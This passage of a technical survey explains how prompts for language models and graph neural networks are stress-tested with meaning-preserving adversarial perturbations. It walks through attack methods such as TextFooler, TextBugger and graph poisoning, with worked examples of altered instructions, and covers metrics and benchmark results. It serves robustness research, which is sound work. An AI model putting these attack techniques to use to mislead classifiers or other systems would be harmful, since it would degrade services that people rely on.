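# Robustness of Prompts for Language and Graph Models to Adversarial Input Perturbations

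## What prompts are and what it means to perturb them

A prompt is an addition to a pre-trained model's input that adapts the model to a particular task. Pre-training sets the model's parameters (its adjustable numbers, also called weights) using a large body of general data. A language model computes probabilities for words from the text around them. Its prompt may be an instruction in ordinary words or a set of learned vectors, which are lists of numbers adjusted during training. A graph neural network (GNN) processes data made of nodes and the edges that join them, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule. Its prompt consists of learned vectors, nodes or edges.

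An adversarial perturbation is a small change to the input, chosen to make the model err. The changes that matter here preserve meaning, so the correct answer stays the same. For example, a negative film review is still negative if one word is misspelt. These perturbations make the model worse at its task without changing the task, whereas jailbreaks and prompt injection are attempts to make the model do something its operator has forbidden or never asked for.

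### One film review, four adaptations

*Making Pre-trained Language Models Better Few-shot Learners* (Gao, Fisch and Chen, 2020) gives the example of labeling the review "No reason to watch it." as positive or negative.

A handwritten prompt changes nothing inside the model. A person writes an instruction and puts the review after it. One instruction in *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* (2026) is "Determine sentiment of the sentence using following options: negative; positive." Other instructions there ask for the sentiment without listing the labels, so the model may well answer "bad" or "unfavourable". Someone then has to decide which label the answer stands for, a step that the survey *Pre-train, Prompt, and Predict* (2021) calls answer mapping. The prompt can also contain worked examples. In a format from *Calibrate Before Use* (2021), the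 review "This movie is amazing!" appears with the answer "Positive", followed by a second review for the model to answer.

A language model represents every word as a vector, and a handwritten prompt can use only the vectors of real words. A soft prompt does the same job with vectors that don't correspond to any word. Training adjusts these vectors until the model gives the right labels, without changing the model's own parameters. According to *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* (2021), the learned vectors amount to less than 0.01% of the parameters in models with more than a billion parameters.

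A prefix is a soft prompt that acts at every layer of the model and not only at the input. Li and Liang (2021), in *Prefix-Tuning*, define it through the activations, the vectors that the model computes at each position of the text. Let h(i) be the stack of activations at position i, over all layers. Then

- h(i) = row i of a learned matrix P, if position i belongs to the prefix;
- h(i) = whatever the frozen model computes from the word at position i and all activations to its left, otherwise.

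Because the prefix comes before everything else, it influences every later position, even though the model's own parameters are unchanged. Li and Liang used prefixes to generate text, training about 0.1% as many parameters as the model contains. Yang and Liu (2022), in *On Robust Prefix-Tuning for Text Classification*, applied the method to classification, with a prefix of ten positions and a 24-layer version of the language model GPT-2. Their input for the example would be the ten learned positions, the review, a fixed question about its sentiment, and a marker after which the model predicts the next word, which should be "negative" if training has succeeded.

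Prompt-based fine-tuning keeps the words of a prompt but also retrains the model. Gao and colleagues worked with RoBERTa-large, a model that had learned in pre-training to fill blanks in sentences. They put the review into a template:

No reason to watch it. It was ___.

They then compared the probabilities of two label words in the blank, "great" for positive and "terrible" for negative. Training on a few labelled reviews (32 in a typical case) adjusts all the model's weights so that the right word becomes more probable. The template and the label words together are the prompt, and their wording affects accuracy even without an attack. With 16 training examples per label, "great" and "terrible" gave 92.7% accuracy on SST-2, a standard set of film reviews. Swapping the two words, so that "terrible" meant positive, gave 83.2%. For a task on sentence pairs, moving the blank from between the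 sentences to the end and dropping the punctuation around it lowered accuracy by more than ten points. Any comparison of robustness between prompting and another method therefore also depends on the chosen template and label words, which may be a lucky or an unlucky choice.

Conventional fine-tuning uses no template. The model turns the review into a vector, and a new output layer turns that vector into a probability for each of the two labels. For RoBERTa-large, this layer has 2,048 parameters, which are initialized randomly and trained together with the rest of the model. Thirty-two examples are little data for learning these parameters, and Gao and colleagues got 81.4% accuracy on SST-2 with this method, lower even than with the swapped label words.

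The four adaptations give an attacker different inputs to change. A handwritten prompt combines two pieces of ordinary text, the instruction and the review, and either can contain a typo. A soft prompt has no spelling, so typos can occur only in the words around it, but this offers little protection. In an example from Yang and Liu, replacing the "m" in the word "remember" with a "k" changed the predicted label of a review from positive to negative, even though the learned prefix was unchanged.

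### Message passing and graph prompts

A GNN begins with a feature vector for each node. In a molecule the features might describe the atom; in a citation network, the words of an article. Each layer then recomputes every node's vector from its own vector and those of its neighbours, which is called message passing. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Graph Prompting for Graph Learning Models*, write one layer as

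H(l) = f(A, H(l−1); θ(l)),

where H(l) holds the vectors of all nodes after layer l, A is the adjacency matrix (a table with a 1 wherever two nodes share an edge and a 0 elsewhere), and θ(l) stands for the layer's parameters. H(0) is the matrix of original features, usually written X.

Suppose three nodes form a chain, A–B–C, with features 0, 2 and 10, and a layer replaces each node's feature with the average of its own and its neighbours' features. (A real layer also multiplies by learned weights and usually applies a non-linear function.) After one round, A has 1, the average of 0 and 2; B has 4, the average of all three; and C has 6. After a second round, A has 2.5, which depends partly on C, two steps away.

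Adding an edge between A and C makes all three nodes neighbours, so after one round each has the value 4. A has gone from 1 to 4 and C from 6 to 4, although no feature has changed. *GPROMPTSHIELD* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2025) argues that graph prompts are inherently more fragile than language prompts, partly because an irrelevant edge is easy to add and message passing spreads its effect. The paper does not measure this difference. The damage from one edge also depends on where it is added. Under plain averaging, a new neighbour makes up a third of the value of a node that had one neighbour before, but only 1/101 of the value of a node that had 99.

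Graph prompts, like text prompts, were developed to reuse one frozen model for many tasks. A GNN may have been pre-trained to predict which nodes share an edge, while the new task is to classify nodes. The prompt is meant to make the pre-trained model work for the new task. Most designs change the input features and leave the model as it is.

The plainest design is GPF, short for Graph Prompt Feature, from Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Universal Prompt Tuning for Graph Neural Networks*. Training finds one vector p, and the user adds it to the features of every node, so that node i enters the model with x(i) + p in place of x(i). Their variant GPF-plus gives each node a vector of its own, x(i) + p(i). A large graph would then need a great many vectors, so in practice GPF-plus learns a small number k of basis vectors and mixes them differently for each node:

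p(i) = α(i,1)·b(1) + … + α(i,k)·b(k).

The weights α(i,j) are positive, sum to 1, and are computed from the node's own features through a learned projection. With k = 1, every node gets the same vector, so GPF-plus reduces to GPF. Both methods train a small output layer on top of the frozen GNN along with the prompt.

Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *All in One*, designed a prompt that is itself a small graph. It has prompt tokens, each a vector as long as a node's features; a token structure, which settles which tokens share an edge; and an inserting pattern, which settles how the tokens attach to the nodes of the input. To "attach" a token means, in their formula, to add a weighted copy of it to a node's features:

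x(i) + w(i,1)·p(1) + w(i,2)·p(2) + …

The weight w(i,k) is the sigmoid of the similarity between token and node, which lies between 0 and 1, but it is set to 0 if that value does not exceed a threshold. All-in-one also turns node classification into graph classification by cutting out the target node's neighbourhood up to a set distance and using it as the input.

The table shows each design applied to the chain A–B–C. The prompt values are arbitrary: GPF uses p = 1, GPF-plus uses separate vectors of 3, 1 and −1, and All-in-one uses a single token of value 1 with a threshold of 0.6.

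| Input | Features of A, B, C | After one round of averaging |
|---|---|---|
| No prompt | 0, 2, 10 | 1, 4, 6 |
| GPF | 1, 3, 11 | 2, 5, 7 |
| GPF-plus | 3, 3, 9 | 3, 5, 6 |
| All-in-one | 0, 2.88, 11.00 | 1.44, 4.63, 6.94 |
| No prompt, edge A–C added | 0, 2, 10 | 4, 4, 4 |

With GPF-plus and All-in-one, an attacker who alters a node's features also alters the prompt that node receives, because the prompt's weights depend on the features. GPF avoids this because its vector is the same whatever the features are. A prompt's accuracy on clean data does not reveal this difference. In the example, All-in-one adds nothing to node A because the similarity, 0.50, is below the threshold of 0.6. If an attacker raises A's feature from 0 to 0.5, the similarity rises to 0.62, the token attaches, and A enters the model with 1.12, more than double the attacker's change. These numbers are invented and are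 not evidence that All-in-one is weak in practice, but they illustrate Fu and colleagues' warning that prompt designs may amplify weaknesses of the underlying model. In 2025, they described the robustness of graph prompting as understudied.

### Threat models

A claim that a prompt is robust means little without a threat model, which is a description of what the attacker can do. Most of a threat model consists of what the attacker changes, when they change it, what they know, and how much they can change.

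Adversarial perturbations of text change either the instruction or the sample, which is the review or question the instruction applies to. Perturbations of graphs change the edges, the node features, or both. An attacker who can change one of these can't necessarily change the others. For example, a person who posts a review on a website controls the review but has no access to the instruction the site's operator wrote, and a user of a social network can add a connection to a stranger more easily than rewrite the stranger's profile.

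The main division of attacks by timing is between evasion and poisoning. In an evasion attack, the attacker changes the inputs given to a finished model and prompt. In a poisoning attack, the attacker makes the change before or during tuning, so that tuning produces a faulty prompt. Song and colleagues point out that poisoning can work even when the model is frozen, because the prompt is learned from a handful of labelled nodes. If the edges around those nodes are false, training fits the prompt to them, and the prompt is then applied to all the other nodes. They tested this mainly with MetaAttack, an older poisoning method for GNNs that solves two nested problems. The inner problem is to work out which parameters a GNN would end up with if it trained on a given altered graph, and the outer problem is to search for the alteration that makes those parameters perform worst.

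Attackers differ in how much they know about the system they attack. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and look at the outputs, which is enough for many text attacks. *PromptRobust* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) uses black-box attacks because they work on commercial models whose parameters are secret. A grey-box attacker knows part of the system. In the experiments of Song and colleagues, this attacker sees the graph and the labels but not the details of the model, and so trains a substitute GNN and attacks that, hoping the same false edges will mislead the real one. A white-box attacker knows the whole system.

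An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the particular defence it faces. Part of Song and colleagues' defence, for instance, gives special prompts to nodes with few neighbours, on the grounds that indiscriminate attacks distort those nodes most easily. An attacker who knew the cut-off could target nodes just above it. Surviving an attack that takes no account of the defence is therefore much weaker evidence of robustness than surviving an adaptive one.

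The budget limits how much an attacker may change the input. For edges it is a count, such as the number of entries in the adjacency matrix that may differ from the original. *Robust Graph Fine-Tuning with Adversarial Graph Prompting* (Zhang, Jiang and Tang, 2026) sets this limit as a fraction r of the nonzero entries. The chain A–B–C has two edges and hence four nonzero entries, since the matrix records each edge in both directions. With r = 0.5, the attacker may change two entries, which adds or removes one edge. For node features, the paper bounds the size of the added noise by a number ε. Text has no equally good measure. A limit on the number of edits does not guarantee that the meaning survives, since changing one letter can be harmless or can turn "now" into "not", so researchers also use similarity scores or ask human readers.

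### The attacker's objective

Most attacks on samples, whether text or graph, are ways of solving one problem. Let f be the prompted model, x an input, y its correct answer and L the loss, a number that grows as the model's output gets further from y. Let C be the set of changes that the budget allows. The attacker looks for the change δ that does the most harm:

maximise L(f(x + δ), y) over all δ in C.

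For a review, "x + δ" means the review after some edits. For a graph, Zhang and colleagues add one matrix of changes to the node features and another to the adjacency matrix, and maximise over both together. The solution is a worst case, so results under attack do not measure how often ordinary typos cause errors. A typo that an attack has selected from thousands of candidates does more damage than an ordinary user's typo. Zhu and colleagues present their attacks as simulations of plausible user mistakes, which is fair in that people do misspell words and use synonyms, but the attacks do not reflect how often such mistakes occur.

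When the target is the instruction, the problem takes a different form. Write [P, x] for an instruction P followed by a sample x. Zhu and colleagues define an attack on the instruction as

maximise the sum of L(f([P + δ, x]), y) over all δ in C,

where the sum runs over every sample in the data set. There is only one δ, and it sits in text that comes before every sample. Their test set of film reviews has 872 samples. An edit to one review can spoil the answer to that review and leaves the other 871 as they were, while an edit to the instruction is present each time the model labels any of them. The attacker's task is harder in return, because one edit has to do harm across many different reviews, and a large sum does not require that every answer be wrong. (A universal trigger, a fixed phrase that the attacker inserts into many samples, resembles an altered instruction in this respect.)

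Changing an edge can affect more answers than changing one sample, but usually fewer than changing an instruction. In the chain, the edge A–C changed the values of A and C in the first round of averaging, and it changes B's value in the second. If all three nodes need labels, this one change affects three answers. In a graph of a million nodes, however, a two-layer GNN spreads an edge's effect only to nearby nodes.

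### Three measures

Accuracy under attack is the share of inputs that the model still answers correctly after the attacker has changed them. Yang and Liu's ordinary prefix-tuned model labelled 92.48% of clean SST-2 reviews correctly, but only 8.84% under TextBugger, an attack that makes small edits to words. Guessing gives about 50% on a task with two labels, but accuracy can fall below this because the attacker looks for an edit that produces the wrong label rather than just adding noise.

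Attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs on which the attack achieves its aim. This definition doesn't specify which inputs belong in the denominator, and the choice can change the rate considerably. Suppose a model labels 90 of 100 reviews correctly, and an attack on only those 90 reduces the number to 60. The attack succeeded on 30 reviews, which is 33% of the 90 it could have spoiled and 30% of all 100. Counting every wrong answer after the attack, including the ten that were wrong before it, gives 40%. If the attack aims for one particular label, inputs that already belong to that label also have to be excluded, since the attack has nothing to change.

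The performance drop rate, which Zhu and colleagues introduced, expresses the loss as a fraction of the clean score:

performance drop rate = 1 − (score under attack ÷ clean score).

The reason for using a ratio was that tasks use different scales. Classification is scored by accuracy and translation by overlap with a reference text, so a loss of ten points does not mean the same on both. A ratio puts the losses on one scale, and a negative value means the altered prompt did better than the original.

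The drop rate does not show how accurate a model is before or after an attack. A fall from 0.90 to 0.60 gives a drop rate of one third (1 − 0.60/0.90), and so does a fall from 0.30 to 0.20 (1 − 0.20/0.30), but the first model still answers most questions correctly after the attack, while the second was wrong most of the time even before it. The ratio is also unstable when the clean score is low. A rise from 0.05 to 0.10, which may reflect only a few lucky answers, gives a drop rate of −1. On a two-label task with equally common labels, a fall from 0.90 to 0.50 gives a drop rate of only 0.44, although a score of 0.50 is no better than chance.

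## How text perturbations are generated

An attacker can change a pixel's brightness slightly in whichever direction raises the loss, but words are discrete and cannot be changed by arbitrarily small amounts. Trying every combination of replacements is also infeasible. If each word of a 20-word review has 50 possible replacements, the review has 51^20 versions, or about 10^34.

Most black-box attacks on text first find the words that the model's answer depends on, then alter those words one at a time until the answer changes. TextFooler, introduced in *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin et al., 2019), works this way. It made an average of 166 queries per text when attacking BERT, an older language model, on film reviews averaging 20 words.

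### Ranking words and replacing them

Let F(X) be the probability that the model gives to the correct answer for a text X. The importance of a word w is the amount by which this probability falls when the attacker removes the word:

I(w) = F(X) − F(X without w).

The attack starts with the word with the highest importance and queries the model with each candidate replacement. If a replacement flips the answer, the search ends. Otherwise the attack keeps the replacement that lowers F the most and moves on to the next word. It fails when it runs out of words or reaches its budget.

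Ranking words by importance requires the model's output probabilities. If a service returns only a label, removing a word usually doesn't change it, so the attacker can't tell which words matter most. An attacker who knows the model's parameters can use gradients instead, as searches for universal triggers do.

Suppose the instruction "Decide the sentiment of this review." precedes the review "No reason to watch it.", and the attacker may change only the instruction. The probabilities in this table and the rest of the example are invented.

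| Word removed | Probability of "negative" | Importance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.82 | |
| sentiment | 0.57 | 0.25 |
| review | 0.71 | 0.11 |
| Decide | 0.76 | 0.06 |
| this | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| the | 0.82 | 0.00 |
| of | 0.82 | 0.00 |

With two labels, the answer flips to "positive" once the probability of "negative" falls below 0.50. The attack will start with "sentiment" and go on to "review".

Jin and colleagues tested how much the ranking contributes by choosing words at random while changing the same share of the text. BERT's accuracy on film reviews was 68.3% under the random attack and 11.5% under the attack that used the ranking. The ranking mattered less in *BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020), which ran a similar test on MNLI, a task in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Accuracy under attack was 7.9% with the most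 important words first, 20.2% in random order and 27.2% with the least important first. The random-order attack could partly make up for its poor order by changing more words, 12.2% compared with 8.8% when the most important came first.

### Character attacks

*TextBugger* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2018) can change a word in five ways: inserting a space, deleting a letter, swapping two neighbouring letters, replacing a letter with one that looks similar or is close to it on the keyboard, or replacing the whole word with one that has a similar vector. In a long text, it first ranks the sentences using the model's confidence in the label when given each sentence alone, then ranks the words within them. It queries the model with all five versions of a word and keeps the most damaging one.

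After each change, TextBugger compares the altered text with the original. It encodes both with the Universal Sentence Encoder, a model that turns a sentence into a single vector, and measures the cosine similarity of the two vectors, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. TextBugger abandons the search if the similarity falls to 0.8 or below.

In the example, deleting a letter from "sentiment" ("sentimnt") lowers the probability of "negative" to 0.63, swapping two letters ("sentmient") lowers it to 0.55, and substituting a look-alike character ("sent1ment") lowers it to 0.52. TextBugger doesn't try inserting a space because it does this only to words of fewer than six letters. The attack keeps "sent1ment" and then changes "review" to "reveiw", which lowers the probability to 0.47. The model now answers "positive" to the instruction "Decide the sent1ment of this reveiw."

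*Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers* (Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2018) introduces DeepWordBug, an attack that requires less computation. It can score a word in four ways. One replaces the word with a marker for "unknown"; the others measure how much the word adds to the text before it, to the text after it, or to both. The attack then swaps, substitutes, deletes or inserts a letter in each top-ranked word until it reaches a limit on edit distance, the number of single-letter changes. This limit, 30 in the main experiments, is its only check on similarity. As published, DeepWordBug does not query the model again after an edit, so it can't pick the most harmful typo or stop as soon as the model's answer changes.

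A typo can affect a model more than a reader because of how the model represents words. The older models that Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues attacked used a dictionary and gave every word outside it the same "unknown" vector. There are about 8 billion possible strings of seven letters, while a dictionary often has no more than 50,000 words. A random edit to a word such as "terrible" therefore almost always made it unknown, which did much the same damage as deleting it.

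Newer language models split text into subword tokens, pieces from a fixed vocabulary. A common word is usually one token, whereas a rare or misspelt word becomes several. The exact pieces depend on the vocabulary, but a split could look like this:

- sentiment → sentiment
- sentmient → sent + mi + ent
- sent1ment → sent + 1 + ment

Each piece has its own vector, which the model learned from all the texts that contained that piece. The misspelt word enters the model as three vectors. None of them is the vector for "sentiment", and one is also the vector for the word "sent". Later layers may still recover the intended word from the pieces and the context, which is why many typos do no harm.

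Tokens are only part of the explanation, because Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues also lowered the accuracy of a model that reads text letter by letter and has no dictionary of words. When the attack used the unknown-word scoring method, this model lost an average of 49% of its clean accuracy over eight data sets, compared with 63% for a model with a dictionary.

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) measured the effect of random typos by swapping one character with its neighbour in tweets about airlines and counting how often the predicted sentiment changed. Across five systems, three of them commercial, the rate ranged from 3.8% to 10.4%.

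### Word attacks

TextFooler replaces words with synonyms. Its candidates are up to 50 words whose vectors, which are designed for finding synonyms, have a cosine similarity of more than 0.7 with the original word's vector. It discards candidates that are a different part of speech, and then those that make the sentence too dissimilar from the original according to the Universal Sentence Encoder. If several of the remaining candidates flip the answer, it chooses the one that keeps the sentence most similar to the original. It doesn't change function words such as "the".

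In the example, TextFooler would reject "sentimental" as a replacement for "sentiment" because it is an adjective. Suppose "sensation" lowers the probability of "negative" to 0.44 but fails the sentence-similarity check, while "feeling" lowers it to 0.58 and "emotion" to 0.54. The attack then uses "emotion" because it lowers the probability more than "feeling" does. For "review", both "critique" (0.48) and "appraisal" (0.45) flip the answer, and the attack uses "critique" because it keeps the sentence more similar to the original. The result is "Decide the emotion of this critique." This probably no longer describes the same task, since "boredom" would be a reasonable answer.

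The sentence check makes the attack weaker but improves its replacements. On film reviews, BERT's accuracy under attack was 11.5% with the check and 6.2% without it. In a sentence about animated faces that were "very expressive", the attack without the check replaced "expressive" with "diction". With the check, it used "affective", an adjective with a related meaning.

BERT-Attack, from Li, Ma and colleagues, uses one language model to attack another. It ranks words by masking them (replacing them with a blank), then uses BERT to predict words that fit each position. Unlike a list of synonyms, these predictions take the rest of the sentence into account, but a word that fits may have a different meaning. In the paper's example, "dog" fits as well as "cat" in "I like the cat." To favour similar words, the attack leaves the original word visible while BERT makes its predictions. It removes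 antonyms only for sentiment tasks, and it does not check during the search whether the whole sentence stays similar to the original.

BERT-Attack's search is faster than TextFooler's. On film reviews averaging 215 words, BERT-Attack needed 454 queries per review and lowered accuracy to 11.4%, while TextFooler needed 1,134 and lowered it to 13.6%.

### Added sentences

StressTest and CheckList keep the original words and add text that should make no difference. Neither uses a search, so they don't need to query the model while making the change.

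StressTest, introduced in *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference* (Naik, Ravichander and colleagues, 2018), adds phrases that are always true, such as "and true is true", to one of the two sentences in an MNLI pair. Logically, this leaves the relation between the sentences unchanged, because for any statement p, "p and true" is true in exactly the same cases as p. The construction has no separate similarity check, but the researchers asked people to label some of the altered pairs. Their labels agreed with the originals 91% of the time when the phrase appeared once and 85% when it appeared five times in a row. The researchers chose the phrase "and false is not true" because models tended to treat "not" as a sign of contradiction. Adding it reduced the accuracy of the best of six models from 74.2% to 39.5%.

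CheckList is a broader set of tests from Ribeiro and colleagues. The relevant test adds random web addresses and user names to tweets, on the assumption that they don't affect the sentiment. These additions changed between 7.4% and 24.8% of predictions, depending on the system.

Zhu and colleagues apply all six attacks to instructions instead of samples. For StressTest, they add the same kind of phrase to the end of the instruction, which would give "Decide the sentiment of this review and true is true." For CheckList, they generate 50 random strings of ten letters and digits to add. The logical argument for StressTest does not strictly apply to instructions, since a command is neither true nor false, although a human reader would presumably ignore the addition.

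### Whether the meaning survives

The researchers who developed the word attacks found that most altered texts kept their meaning, but less reliably on tasks with sentence pairs. Jin and colleagues found that human labels for the original and altered texts agreed for 92% of film reviews and 85% of sentence pairs. Li, Ma and colleagues found that BERT-Attack lowered people's accuracy in labelling the texts from 91% to 85% on film reviews and from 90% to 70% on sentence pairs from MNLI.

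Sentence pairs are harder to perturb because a small difference in meaning can change the correct answer. Jin and colleagues give the example of replacing "kid" with "girl". This hardly matters for the sentiment of a review, but "a girl is running" does not follow from "a kid with red hat is running". Li, Ma and colleagues list a successful attack that changes "Some rooms have balconies" to "Many rooms have balconies". The second sentence of the pair claims that all the rooms have balconies, and the original label is "contradiction". After the change, the model answered "neutral", which is defensible because many rooms can have balconies whether or not all of them do.

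Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial GLUE*, tested the attacks against a stricter standard. They were building AdvGLUE, a benchmark of altered examples from five tasks in GLUE, a standard collection of language tests. It includes SST-2 and MNLI and draws on 14 attack methods. For the automatic attacks that search for or rewrite text, the construction worked as follows:

1. Generate altered texts against three models: BERT, RoBERTa and a combination of RoBERTa models.
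2. Keep a text only if it also misleads the two models it was not made for.
3. Discard word-level examples in which more than 15% of the words have changed. For rewritten sentences, keep those with the highest similarity to the original according to BERTScore, a measure that uses BERT's vectors.
4. Show each remaining text to five trained annotators. Keep it if at least four agree on a label and that label is the original one.

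Wang and colleagues did not apply this filter to StressTest, CheckList's random additions or the human-written examples, because they considered these valid by construction or already checked by people.

The next table gives attack success rates before and after filtering, averaged over the three models. Each rate is a share of the samples that the model answered correctly before the attack. After filtering, an attack counts as successful only if the altered text passed every filtering step. The last column gives Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement among annotators, calculated before the filter removes disputed examples. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means complete agreement.

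| Attack and task | Success before filtering | Success after filtering | Agreement before filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextBugger, SST-2 | 88.1% | 8.9% | 0.50 |
| TextFooler, SST-2 | 95.4% | 9.0% | 0.20 |
| BERT-Attack, SST-2 | 39.8% | 4.0% | 0.24 |
| TextBugger, MNLI | 69.4% | 8.9% | 0.53 |
| TextFooler, MNLI | 61.5% | 1.6% | 0.24 |
| BERT-Attack, MNLI | 65.0% | 2.6% | 0.32 |

Annotators agreed much more about TextBugger's texts than about texts with replaced words. Readers can usually still recognise a misspelt word, but a bad synonym leaves them unsure what the writer meant.

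Wang and colleagues' own breakdown does not support their statement that around 90% of the automatic examples either changed the meaning or misled the annotators. The filter removed about 60–80% of the examples because they failed to mislead the other models or changed too many words, neither of which makes an example invalid. Of the rest, it removed 30–40% because annotators disagreed and 20–30% because the label had changed. If both shares refer to all the examples that reached the annotators, people rejected 50–70% of them. Even this may not be typical of the attacks' raw output, because the requirement in step 2 may favour invalid examples. If a text's meaning has really changed, all three models are likely to change their answers correctly, and the filter would count them as misled.

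The amount of change also varies between studies of the same attack. Li, Ji and colleagues reported that TextBugger changed less than 10% of the words in film reviews when attacking commercial services. *ReinforceBug* (2021), which presents a rival attack, found that TextBugger changed more than 59% of the words on average in its own tests. TextBugger also altered 97.67% of the web addresses in a set of tweets, which breaks the links even if a reader can still recognise the addresses.

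### Perturbations written by the model under attack

PromptAttack, from *An LLM can Fool Itself* (Xu and colleagues, 2023), prompts a language model to write the adversarial text instead of searching word by word. The prompt contains the original sample and its correct label, an instruction to write a new version that keeps the meaning but makes the same model answer wrongly, and the kind of edit to make, which may affect characters, words or the whole sentence. An attacker can therefore get a fluent paraphrase without a list of synonyms or a ranking of words.

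The model may change the meaning of the original text, so PromptAttack applies a fidelity filter. The filter rejects versions that change too large a share of the words or whose BERTScore similarity to the original is too low. AdvGLUE used the same kinds of automatic check before human review, and reviewers still rejected many of the examples that passed. A version that passes PromptAttack's filter may therefore still have a different correct answer from the original.

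### What a search can establish

A successful attack proves that the model has a weakness on that input, once a person has confirmed that the correct answer is unchanged. If an attack fails, a search with different candidates or a larger budget might still succeed. Li, Ji and colleagues ran two character attacks, DeepWordBug and TextBugger, on the same set of film reviews to test TheySay, a commercial sentiment service. DeepWordBug succeeded on 9.5% of the reviews, which on its own would have suggested that the service was robust, but TextBugger succeeded on 94.3%.

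*A Context Aware Approach for Generating Natural Language Attacks* (2020) reports an attack that reduced accuracy 15% further than TextFooler on average, while changing fewer words. Ranking words by the effect of removing them can underrate repeated words. In "a terrible, terrible film", removing either "terrible" leaves the other in place, so both may get a low score even if changing both would flip the answer.

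Searching for adversarial changes to an instruction also takes many model queries. Zhu and colleagues needed an average of about 100 passes through a data set to produce one altered instruction, or roughly 87,000 answers for their 872 film reviews. They considered this too costly for GPT-4 and tested GPT-4 with instructions altered to mislead ChatGPT, so their GPT-4 results do not show what a direct search would have found.

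## Benchmark measurements of handwritten prompts

The first large benchmark of altered instructions was PromptRobust, which Zhu and colleagues released in 2023 under the name PromptBench. They changed only the instruction, not the samples. More recent benchmarks mostly alter the question instead of the instruction, and they use changes fixed in advance rather than searching for the most harmful ones.

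### Instructions altered by search

PromptRobust covers 13 data sets and eight kinds of task, including sentiment, grammar, translation, reading comprehension and mathematics. For each data set, Zhu and colleagues prepared ten instructions that describe the task and ten that assign a role, such as "In the role of a sentiment analysis tool". They used each instruction alone (zero-shot) and with three worked examples after it (few-shot), giving four types of prompt. They then attacked the three instructions of each type that had scored best on clean data. Because these instructions were picked for their high scores, changing them is more likely to lower the score than to raise it, so a little of the measured damage may come from this selection.

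The search covered five models: Google's Flan-T5-large and Flan-UL2, the open chat models Vicuna-13B and Llama 2 13B, and ChatGPT. With three instructions of each of four types, 13 data sets, seven attacks and five models, there would be 5,460 altered instructions. Vicuna and Llama 2 gave meaningless output on four of the data sets, and excluding those cases removes 672 instructions, leaving 4,788.

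Six of the attacks are the character, word and sentence methods described above. The seventh imitates people from different countries. GPT-4 wrote ten versions of an instruction in each of six languages, and Google Translate turned them back into English.

The table gives the average performance drop rate for each attack, with its standard deviation. The third column is the unweighted mean of the paper's figures for the 13 data sets. The last column is the same mean, excluding instructions that human readers judged unacceptable.

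| Attack | Reported average | Mean of 13 data sets | Mean without rejected instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Attack (words) | 0.33 ± 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| TextFooler (words) | 0.31 ± 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| Translation | 0.22 ± 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| TextBugger (characters) | 0.21 ± 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| DeepWordBug (characters) | 0.17 ± 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| CheckList (added text) | 0.12 ± 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
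| StressTest (added text) | 0.11 ± 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.13 |

The reported averages are lower than the plain means, and the paper does not explain why. Its introduction also gives a drop of 39% for word-level attacks, which matches neither column. The attacks rank in the same order in both columns, with replacing words doing the most damage and adding irrelevant text the least.

The standard deviations are about as large as the averages or larger. An average drop rate of 0.33 with a standard deviation of 0.34 covers some instructions that lost little performance and others that stopped working, so the average is a poor prediction for any single instruction.

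Adding three worked examples to the instructions lowered the average drop rate from between 0.33 and 0.34 to 0.21. The examples probably helped because they show the task and the permitted labels a second time, so the model can recover both when the instruction is damaged.

### Differences between the models

Average drop rates were 0.08 for both Flan-UL2 and GPT-4, 0.13 for Flan-T5-large, 0.18 for ChatGPT, 0.51 for Llama 2 and 0.69 for Vicuna. Size does not explain this order, since Flan-T5-large is the smallest model, with 0.8 billion parameters, and had a lower drop rate than three larger ones.

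Vicuna's figure is a poor measure of robustness because the model could hardly do the tasks even without perturbations. Its average accuracy on clean SST-2 reviews was 21%, far below chance, so it must often have answered with something other than a label.

GPT-4's drop rate of 0.08 probably understates what a direct search would have done, because GPT-4 saw only instructions optimised against ChatGPT. Zhu and colleagues tested how well such instructions transfer between other models and found that the instructions usually lost most of their effect. BERT-Attack instructions made for ChatGPT had a drop rate of 0.05 on Flan-T5-large, compared with 0.21 for instructions made for Flan-T5-large itself. Those made for Flan-T5-large had a drop rate of 0.18 on ChatGPT, compared with 0.34 for a direct attack. GPT-4's 0.08 is also an average of very uneven rates, which were 0.27 under BERT-Attack,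 0.18 under TextFooler, and between −0.02 and 0.03 under the other five attacks.

GPT-4 did much worse when both the instructions and the samples were adversarial. Zhu and colleagues combined their altered instructions with samples from AdvGLUE, the filtered benchmark of altered examples. GPT-4's average accuracy over five tasks was 81.5% with clean instructions and clean samples, 66.9% with clean instructions and AdvGLUE samples, and 10.7% with TextFooler's instructions and AdvGLUE samples. In the last condition, its accuracy on SST-2 was 2.0%, which is too far below chance to be explained by GPT-4 simply misjudging more reviews. The altered instructions more likely led it to reverse the labels or to answer in a form that the scoring did not recognise. Zhu and colleagues observed the second kind of failure elsewhere, when one model asked for a sentiment replied "None of the above choices"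 after a DeepWordBug attack.

### Meaning and attention in PromptRobust

Five volunteers compared 100 altered instructions with their originals and judged at least 85% of them acceptable. They did not rate the CheckList and StressTest additions. Their standard was generous, since they accepted changing "Resolve the following mathematical question associated with" to "Resolve the following mathematical answer along with", although the altered version no longer clearly asks for a solution. But they rejected changing "choose between" positive and negative to "pause between".

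Leaving out the rejected instructions lowers the mean drop rate for the two word-level attacks by about 0.05. By the volunteers' standard, changes in meaning account for some but not most of the damage. A stricter standard would presumably remove more. The paper doesn't explain how readers who saw a sample of 100 could filter the whole collection.

To find out why altered instructions cause errors, Zhu and colleagues calculated how strongly the loss responds to each word. They took the gradient of the loss for each token, summed the gradients of the tokens in each word, and rescaled the length of the result to lie between 0 and 1. They call this score attention, though it differs from the attention weights inside a language model.

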